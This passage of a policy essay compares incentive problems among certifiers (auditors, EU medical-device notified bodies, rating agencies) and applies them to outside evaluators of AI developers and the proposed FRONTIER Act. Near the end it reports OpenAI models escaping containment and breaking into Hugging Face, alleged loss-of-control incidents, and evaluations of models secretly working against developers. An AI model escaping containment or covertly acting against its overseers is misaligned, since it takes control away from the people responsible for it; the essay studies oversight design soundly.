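An auditor that missed problems would then lose work, since its client is the insurer that pays for them. Investors could also compare companies' premiums. If two companies each buy $100 million of cover, and one pays $1 million while the other pays $3 million, the insurer evidently trusts the first company's accounts more. Dontoh and Ronen, in *Financial Statements Insurance*, expect companies to seek better audits to lower their premiums.

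The plan remains a proposal. Its hardest problem is the size of the losses. Enron was once worth more than $60 billion, and no insurer would cover a loss near that size for one company. If the policy limit is low, the insurer has less reason to pay for a thorough audit. Claims can also arrive together. An insurer covering 1,000 companies, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a claim, would expect five claims a year and almost never more than 15. But if many of those companies use the same accounting trick, or a recession exposes several years of fraud at once, the insurer could face 50 claims. Cunningham (2004), in *Choosing Gatekeepers*, generally favours the idea but is unsure how to keep insurers solvent if the whole reporting system depends on them.

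Bond insurers give some idea of what could happen. Companies such as Ambac guaranteed municipal bonds for decades, then began to guarantee mortgage securities and CDOs as well. Having their own capital at risk didn't stop them from making the same mistake about house prices as the rating agencies. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

Delayed claims are a smaller problem than delayed damage to a reputation, because an insurer still owes the money even if none of its clients leave. But false accounts can take years to come to light, and by then the people who sold the policy may have collected their bonuses and left. The delay also makes the risk hard to price. According to CFO, when Ronen presented the idea, members of the audience doubted that actuaries could estimate the risk reliably or that insurers could make money from the insurance.

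Price competition could then make the premium a less reliable signal. The D&O Diary's *An alternative to auditor liability caps* (2007) describes how insurance for auditors is scarce in some periods and easier to find in others. In a scarce period, a company with sound accounts might look suspicious because it can't get insurance. When insurers are competing hard for business, the one that most underestimates a company's risk is likely to offer the lowest premium and win the contract. The insurer's owners will eventually pay for that mistake, but until then investors will take the low premium as a sign of good accounts.

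## Licensing, inspecting and removing certifiers

A supervisor can let firms choose and pay their certifiers but make leniency riskier for the certifiers. It can refuse licences to unqualified applicants, inspect certificates that certifiers have already issued, send in undercover customers, and suspend or remove certifiers that fail.

Supervision matters most where the client and the certifier both gain from leniency, because neither will report it. An investor who loses money on a bond will eventually ask who rated it, but someone who breathes exhaust fumes can't trace them to the garage that passed the car. In a market like car inspection, there is almost no chance that leniency will be exposed unless a supervisor looks for it.

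Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Suppose a certifier makes $1 million a year, values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today, and could earn $200,000 by being lenient to one client. If the supervisor would remove it from the market in a year's time, it would lose $9 million in today's money, so a 2.5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. A two-month suspension would cost it only about $170,000, so leniency would be profitable even if the supervisor caught every case.

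### Inspections of American auditors

Until 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors look at a firm's internal quality controls and a selection of its audits. NACD's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* reports that they usually review 50 to 60 audits for each Big Four firm. They judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, so a serious deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. They don't redo the audit, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers repeated readings.

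DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing public companies when the new system arrived. Those that left had more often avoided the old peer reviews or broken the PCAOB's rules, and they had worse results when reviewed. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. This suggests that supervision can raise standards just by making the market unattractive to weak certifiers.

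Fargher, Jiang and Yu disagree in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*. They compared the auditors that left with the small firms that took over their clients, and found no difference in how often clients restated their accounts or in how much they used accounting judgements to adjust profits. The new auditors may have issued more warnings only because they didn't know the clients yet. But breaking the supervisor's rules is itself a bad sign. Some of the 600 auditors that left were probably poor, while others may have had too few public clients to justify the cost of an inspection.

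The best evidence on inspections comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies listed on American exchanges need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Those it could inspect gave more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had shown no such difference before inspections began. Because governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect, the result is unlikely to come from better auditors volunteering for inspection. Auditors may have issued some unnecessary warnings to protect themselves, but that wouldn't explain why their clients manipulated earnings less.

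Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, found that inspections also improved the same auditors' work for companies not listed in the United States. The auditors therefore seem to have changed how they worked in general, not just on the audits that an American inspector might examine.

China did not let American audit inspectors in until 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined, which were by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The sample is small, and inspectors tend to pick risky audits, but the findings show that access was valuable.

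Inspections have to work against pressure from clients. An auditor that corrects its methods usually charges more and issues more adverse opinions on internal controls, and both make clients more likely to dismiss it. Clients put little pressure on auditors to improve. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites earlier research that found little sign of American companies leaving auditors with bad inspection reports. In the paper's 2015 version, DeFond and Lennox nevertheless conclude that inspections improved internal control audits, because auditors had to correct the faults that inspectors found. Investors may value better audits more than managers do. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that markets reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections began, as they should if investors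 trusted the figures more.

More frequent inspection may help too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* finds that small and midsize firms that the PCAOB inspects every year do better audits, and charge higher fees, than those it inspects every three years. But firms get annual inspections because they have many public clients, so their size and experience may explain part of the gap.

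### The inspector in 2026

According to the SEC's *An Investor Protection Call for a Commitment to Professional Skepticism*, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion rose from 29% in the 2020 inspections to 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022. The rate for the Big Four alone fell from 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

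George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance alone would produce a one-year fall this large about once in 14,000 times. The calculation treats the inspected audits as a random sample, but inspectors don't choose them at random, so a move towards inspecting easier audits could also have lowered the rate.

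Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, and the four firms' reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. A firm can challenge draft findings before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC. The law keeps those challenges secret, so Kramer has no direct evidence. Better audits could also explain the change, since the rate was already falling. Outsiders can't tell from the inspector's own figures whether auditors became stricter or the inspector became more lenient, and later restatements will be a better guide.

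The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The SEC has also set up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors, a sign that it may take over most of the PCAOB's enforcement work, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

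The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend more time on audit firms' quality-control systems and to use individual audits mainly to check how those systems work in practice. Logothetis argues in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that a few dozen hand-picked audits reveal little about a firm that carries out thousands. He cites Andersen, where people sometimes knew the right accounting answer but the firm couldn't make sure it prevailed.

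This is a reasonable point, but a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and still give in to an important client. The law also keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, so the new approach could leave investors with less information. Logothetis says the new approach won't make reports less transparent.

Meanwhile, the board has loosened the quality-control standard that the plan depends on. It dropped a requirement for outside oversight of firms' quality control and narrowed the cases in which a firm that finds a fault in one audit must look for it in others (PCAOB, 2026). The board says the changes cut costs without weakening investor protection. The SEC approved them on November 2, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, and they take effect on December 15, 2026.

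### Breast implants and the certifier's duty

The European Union relies on private certifiers for medical devices. A manufacturer of anything riskier than a simple bandage must usually hire a "notified body", a company that a national authority has approved to check devices and the factories that make them. The manufacturer can choose one in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU.

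The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany to certify the quality system for its breast implants. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. According to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*, it affected about 300,000 women in 65 countries.

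TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and nobody has shown that TÜV was lenient in order to keep a client. TÜV failed because it reviewed procedures and documents, so a manufacturer willing to forge documents could pass. Any plan to inspect audit firms mainly through their quality systems carries the same risk.

PIP became insolvent, so patients sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that certification exists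 to protect patients. It left national courts to decide under national law whether patients could claim damages from the certifier, which Palmer and Campbell (2017) describe as the central question in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

Those courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In another case in 2020, however, it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. A French court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women in January 2017, and a Paris appeal court also found it negligent in 2021.

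The EU court's ruling gave certifiers an incentive not to look for problems, because their duty begins only when there is evidence of one. A supervisor can correct this by specifying the checks in advance. The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years, and the later regulation requires them at least once every five years.

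Even a clear duty covers only what the rules require a certifier to check. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, give the example of Rana Plaza, a factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. TÜV's Indian affiliate had audited a factory in the building against a code of conduct for suppliers, and it avoided questions of liability because the code didn't cover the building's structural soundness.

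### The fake hip

In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether notified bodies would accept a dangerous product. They invented a metal hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and wrote in its file that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions. They took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

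The notified bodies competed on price, speed and how likely they were to approve the product. Their quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Some were willing to leave out crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. One in Hungary said that its clients rarely if ever failed. An official at a Czech body told the reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip, and that the Czech one varied its fee with the result.

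This is direct evidence of certifiers offering leniency to win a client, but it doesn't show how often they followed through. The approvals were provisional, and the certifier SGS says in Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* that its full technical review would have caught the problem. A salesperson might also promise more than the company's engineers would later approve. Even so, a manufacturer with something to hide could have learned from these conversations which certifiers to hire.

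### Fewer certifiers and a longer queue

From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in inspecting notified bodies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) set common rules for approving and supervising them. Some notified bodies lost their approval or gave it up, and the total fell from 75 to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe to ensure safe use of medical software*.

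A new Medical Device Regulation followed in 2017. It required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body apply for approval again. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance of medical AI devices?* describes the other main changes. Notified bodies may not sell a manufacturer advice about a device they are assessing, and national authorities must review a sample of the notified bodies' clinical assessments.

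Approvals came slowly. Only 11 notified bodies had been approved by February 2020, a few months before the regulation was due to apply, and only 37 by January 2023, according to *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*. Gesundheit Österreich (2026) counted 53 by early 2026, though that figure includes bodies approved only for diagnostic tests.

Stricter rules reduce capacity because they leave fewer certifiers and make each certificate take more work. In a hypothetical case, 75 certifiers each handle 200 files a year, or 15,000 in total. If only 37 remain and each file takes twice as long, they can handle 3,700, about a quarter as many.

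By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the EU's new medical device regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The EU had already delayed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Many devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates for a decade after the reform was passed.

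Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, tried to compare the lives saved and lost:

| Effect in Germany | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Avoided by safer devices | 225 to 1,875 a year |
| Caused by manufacturers withdrawing devices | 163 to 1,884 a year |
| Caused by delays in certification | 700 to 4,200 in total |

The yearly ranges for benefit and harm are almost the same, so we can't really tell from the model whether the regulation does more good than harm. The benefit estimate assumes that stricter rules prevent three quarters of deaths from faulty devices, and it relies on a guess at how many such deaths there are. Official reports record only about 17 a year, which is almost certainly too few. The harm comes from useful devices disappearing. Gandjour estimates that modern devices prevent about 19,000 deaths a year in Germany,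 so if devices that provide 1% of that benefit disappeared and nothing replaced them, about 190 more people would die each year. Products with few buyers, such as devices for children, are most at risk because a new certificate can cost more than the profit from selling them.

The shortage of certifiers probably reduces catering. A manufacturer that has waited a year for its notified body can hardly threaten to switch, because it would have to wait again for another. The prospect of another wait also keeps manufacturers stuck with certifiers that are slow or overpriced.

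In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, with more checks for riskier devices. This would free up scarce experts, whose time is poorly spent repeating full assessments of devices with long safe records. But it would also rely more on the reviews between assessments, which is where TÜV failed with PIP.

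The EU might have avoided much of the backlog by approving enough notified bodies before setting the deadline. Faveri and Auld, who reviewed certification of biofuels, food safety and data privacy, warn governments not to assume that competent certifiers will exist when a law requires them.

### Making companies change their auditor

Supervisors can also limit how long a certifier may keep a client. Since 2016, EU rules have generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Countries can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it uses two auditors jointly. The company still chooses the new firm, unlike under South Korea's assignment system.

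Mandatory rotation is meant to make each client less valuable to its auditor. If an auditor values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, a client that might stay forever is worth ten years' profit. With a ten-year limit, a new client is worth about 6.5 years' profit, and one with two years left is worth 1.9. Rotation therefore protects an auditor's independence least in the early years, when the auditor also knows the client least, and most as the limit approaches.

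Evidence from Italy, which has required listed companies to rotate auditors since 1975, fits this fairly well. Mara Cameran and two colleagues found in 2016 that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before they had to leave. A 2015 study by Cameran and others found that the quality of companies' earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. New auditors spent about 17% more hours than usual on the first audit but charged about 16% less, and their later fees more than made up for the discount. South Korea required rotation every six years from 2006 to 2010, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett found that fees rose while audit quality hardly changed.

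Rotation has other benefits that are harder to measure. An auditor who knows that a competitor will soon read its files has a reason to keep them in order, and the newcomer may spot an error that its predecessor had stopped noticing. But rotation can also make opinion shopping easier to hide. Investors may become suspicious when a company dismisses its auditor early, but a company that is required to change auditors can pick a more agreeable one without having to explain the change. To prevent this, EU rules require the audit committee to put forward at least two candidates and justify its preference. The choice may still be limited, because one of the four large firms is leaving and another may be ruled out by its consulting work.

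In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring companies to rotate auditors. In 2013 the US House voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea. Given the mixed findings, requiring all companies to rotate looks hard to justify on audit quality alone, though the case is stronger for companies that have kept the same auditor for decades.

### When certifiers choose their supervisor

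Supervisors, like certifiers, can lower their standards if those they oversee can choose among them. Under Europe's old medical device rules, a certifier, called a notified body, needed approval only from the country where it was based, and could then certify products for the whole EU. A certifier that wanted a lenient supervisor could set up in a country that had one. That country gained jobs and fees, while most of the patients at risk from a bad certificate lived in other countries.

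The EU responded by taking part of the decision away from the national authority. When a certifier applies, the Commission now appoints a team of experts, normally three, to assess it alongside the country's own officials, under the rules reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified bodies*. The authority also may not compete with certifiers by selling the same services.

Many other certifiers and laboratories answer to an accreditor, an organisation that checks whether they are competent. Since 2010, EU law has allowed only one accreditor per country, forbidden accreditors to compete and generally required certifiers to use the one in their own country. In the United States, several accreditors compete for fees from laboratories. A laboratory that loses clients when it is strict may then look for an accreditor that won't question its favourable results. Accreditors evaluate one another under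 international agreements, as American audit firms did before 2002, but an evaluator who expects to be evaluated in return has a reason to be lenient.

Port inspectors provide an independent check on the countries that supervise ship certifiers. Shipowners can register a ship in almost any country, and that country usually lets private classification societies carry out its safety inspections. The owner chooses and pays the society. When the ship reaches a European port, local inspectors can board it and detain it if it is unsafe. They publish how often they detain ships from each country and ships inspected by each society, and they use those records to decide which ships to inspect next. An owner who picks a lenient country and a lenient society can therefore expect more visits from port inspectors, whom none of the three chose.

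## What this means for auditing AI developers

Most outside organisations that test advanced AI systems are small nonprofits that depend on a handful of very large companies for access. Nobody has settled how to pay them, and few laws specify what they must check. They have hardly begun to compete with each other, so the best available evidence of how competition might affect them comes from older certification markets.

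### A few small evaluators

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

Evaluators get their money in different ways. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluators from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

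METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that developers have given METR access to and free use of their models. The assessments METR made in 2025 without a company's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model.

An evaluator that refuses fees can therefore still have a reason to please developers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators must stay on developers' "good side". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they are careful because they want developers to let them back in.

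Developers also decide how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least 20 are often necessary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio published these details because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers discount a rushed test, but it doesn't give the evaluator more time.

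On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method.

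In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Because the four have different tasks, OpenAI can't simply publish the most favourable of four opinions on the same question, but this also prevents readers from comparing the evaluators to see which is lenient.

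Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a more familiar weakness. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it could lose more than the evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic. Garages that inspect cars but depend on repair work are in much the same position.

### Who controls the report

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But as late as October 5 they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic says this account doesn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says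 it doesn't seek approval of whole reports and only redacts confidential information.

Developers have secrets to protect, and an evaluator that works for several of them could pass ideas to a competitor. But readers need some of those secrets to judge the risk. If a developer can block a report, the public sees mostly favourable ones, as bond investors did when issuers hid low ratings. Anthropic's rule for new evaluators could also discourage stricter newcomers, because they couldn't build a reputation on findings that their clients might not let them publish.

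METR and Redwood Research faced this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR took no payment. The work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits, and the investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

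They also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. This shows that evaluators can feel pressure even from a client who doesn't pay them, though it doesn't show that the report was lenient.

Evaluators also need employees to speak frankly to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that.

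### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. A government would decide what safety results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned that idea into model legislation for licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers could choose to hire an IVO and would get some protection from lawsuits in return.

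The argument for private verifiers is that legislators and civil servants know less about advanced AI than the companies building it, and that a test written into law could be out of date within months. Private verifiers could change their tests faster, and one that found a cheaper or more accurate test would win business from the others.

Supporters know that verifiers might compete by being lenient. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". The main safeguard is the licence. Fathom (2026) says verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator penalise developers. Scholl points out that Fathom's plan doesn't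 include this power, so a verifier's only serious sanction is to stop certifying the developer, which would reduce its own income.

### The case against

In the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Scholl objects that developers would typically choose and pay their independent verification organization. Scholl expects verifiers to enforce the government's minimum requirements and then compete on speed and cost. Some business customers might even prefer a developer with an undemanding verifier, taking this as a sign that the company was concentrating on useful features.

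Competition can reward strictness if the client has to convince a sceptical buyer, as S&P's insurance ratings showed. Large companies do ask hard questions before relying on an AI model, but mostly about whether it works and keeps their data safe. A bank has little reason to pay more for a model because a strict verifier checked that it couldn't help someone make a biological weapon. For catastrophic risks, the developer's customers are like motorists, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

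Developers currently want to convince the public and legislators, which gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power. This may explain why the companies promised more independence after this year's incidents. That motive could weaken once a certificate satisfies a law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. But a developer can end a voluntary evaluation when it becomes inconvenient.

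Scholl also argues that assigning verifiers at random, the obvious cure for client pressure, would remove the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. This would be true of a pure lottery, but a regulator could give more work to verifiers that performed well, as the Senate's plan for rating agencies would have allowed. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator, if the regulator could tell good work from bad.

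### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on July 23 with five original cosponsors. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including its third-party audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

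The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require two kinds of outside check. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally, and would report at least every six months.

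This second check addresses a weakness of reviews that only compare a company's conduct with its own procedures, but it requires much more judgement. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. One honest verifier might put that chance at 2% and another at 8%, so a developer that knew their views could pass just by choosing the first.

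The developer would choose its own IVO. Neither the licensing rules nor the verification section requires the government to assign one, or requires the developer to switch after a certain number of years. They also don't require a developer to explain why it replaced its IVO, although American companies sometimes have to do this when they replace an auditor. The regulator could probably add such a disclosure rule under its general powers.

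The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Such a ban would help only a little anyway, as New York's fixed-price emissions tests show.

Two other provisions address problems that evaluators have today. A developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The IVO must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. But the developer could still sound out several IVOs before hiring one, or learn an IVO's likely conclusion in conversation before the report is written, much as bond issuers once did through previews of their ratings.

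The public would see less than the government. The developer publishes the report and can redact it to protect trade secrets, security and some other interests, though officials can ask for a review of redactions that seem too broad. Verifiers' reports to the government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

### When losing a licence is a real threat

The regulator must revoke an IVO's licence if it finds that models the IVO verified failed to achieve acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report faults in writing. It could also lead them to list every fault they can think of to protect themselves, which might make the serious warnings harder to notice among the trivial ones.

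Revocation would cost an IVO all its future income, but in a market with very few clients, losing even one by being strict is also expensive. Suppose that an IVO has several equally valuable clients, that one of them will leave unless the IVO is lenient, and that profit a year from now is worth 90% of profit today. This is how likely revocation must be for refusing to pay:

| Number of clients | If revocation would come at once | If it would come after five years |
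|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.7% |

A small chance of ruin can deter an audit firm with hundreds of clients from lowering its standards. An IVO with three clients would need to expect about a one-in-three chance of losing its licence, even if revocation were immediate. An IVO with a single client would never gain by refusing to lower its standards, because losing the client would be as bad as losing the licence. Reuters reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but leave a fee-paid evaluator more dependent on one client.

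The table leaves out professional pride and the wish to prevent a disaster, which probably matter more at a nonprofit founded to reduce AI risk than at a garage. Donations also make losing a client less damaging to such a group. But if the market grows, firms that care mostly about fees will probably enter it.

The chance of revocation depends on someone noticing that the verifier was wrong, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal its mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each have two clients for ten years. Each of the strict verifier's clients has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and each of the lax one's has a 1% chance. The strict verifier would have a 98% chance of finishing the ten years with a clean record, and the lax one would have an 82% chance, so a clean record would barely help the regulator tell them apart. Waiting for real-world outcomes also means waiting for the harm that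 the law is supposed to prevent.

Smaller incidents would provide evidence sooner, much as restatements do for audits. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the one at Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. A regulator could then check whether the developer's IVO had warned of the problem. It would have to allow for the fact that some developers report more incidents because they look harder for them.

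The regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs exist. Governments have been reluctant to lose another large audit firm for the same reason. The bill sets daily fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for IVOs, although the regulator could make rules requiring an IVO to correct its work. A range of penalties short of revocation would be easier to use, so the threat of them would be more believable.

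### Extra assessments and immunity

The regulator could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. This is the bill's closest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat, which were part of a package under which assigned auditors became more accurate. But the bill doesn't set a minimum number of extra assessments or require a different IVO to do them. If the developer can choose who does the extra assessment, it could pick a lenient verifier for that too.

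IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property couldn't sue the IVO. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments.

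There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators some protection from liability. Under the bill, $1 billion of damage from a single incident counts as a catastrophe, and an evaluator with $71 million could pay only about 7% of that. Unlimited liability would compensate few victims, and it would drive away small evaluators, who would have even more reason to withdraw than the rating agencies did after Dodd-Frank.

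But the immunity also protects an IVO that is merely reckless, such as one that signs a report without reading the test results. American rating agencies had no such protection even before Dodd-Frank. Capped liability for recklessness would be a better compromise, since an evaluator could insure against it and would still have something to lose.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. These reports could reveal a problem early, but the office couldn't reopen an assessment or punish an IVO.

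The bill does more than the European Union did to guard against a shortage of certifiers. The largest developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the regulator first licensed one with capacity for a client, so the deadline couldn't arrive before any certifier existed. But the bill doesn't ensure that there will be several to choose from, and if there is only one, six developers could end up waiting for it.

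### State laws

Illinois has passed a bill requiring developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 1, 2028, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) endorsed the bill. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, started AVERI in January 2026. AVERI argues that a credible audit needs deep access to private information, and it has defined four levels of assurance. If reports state which level an audit reached, readers can at least tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

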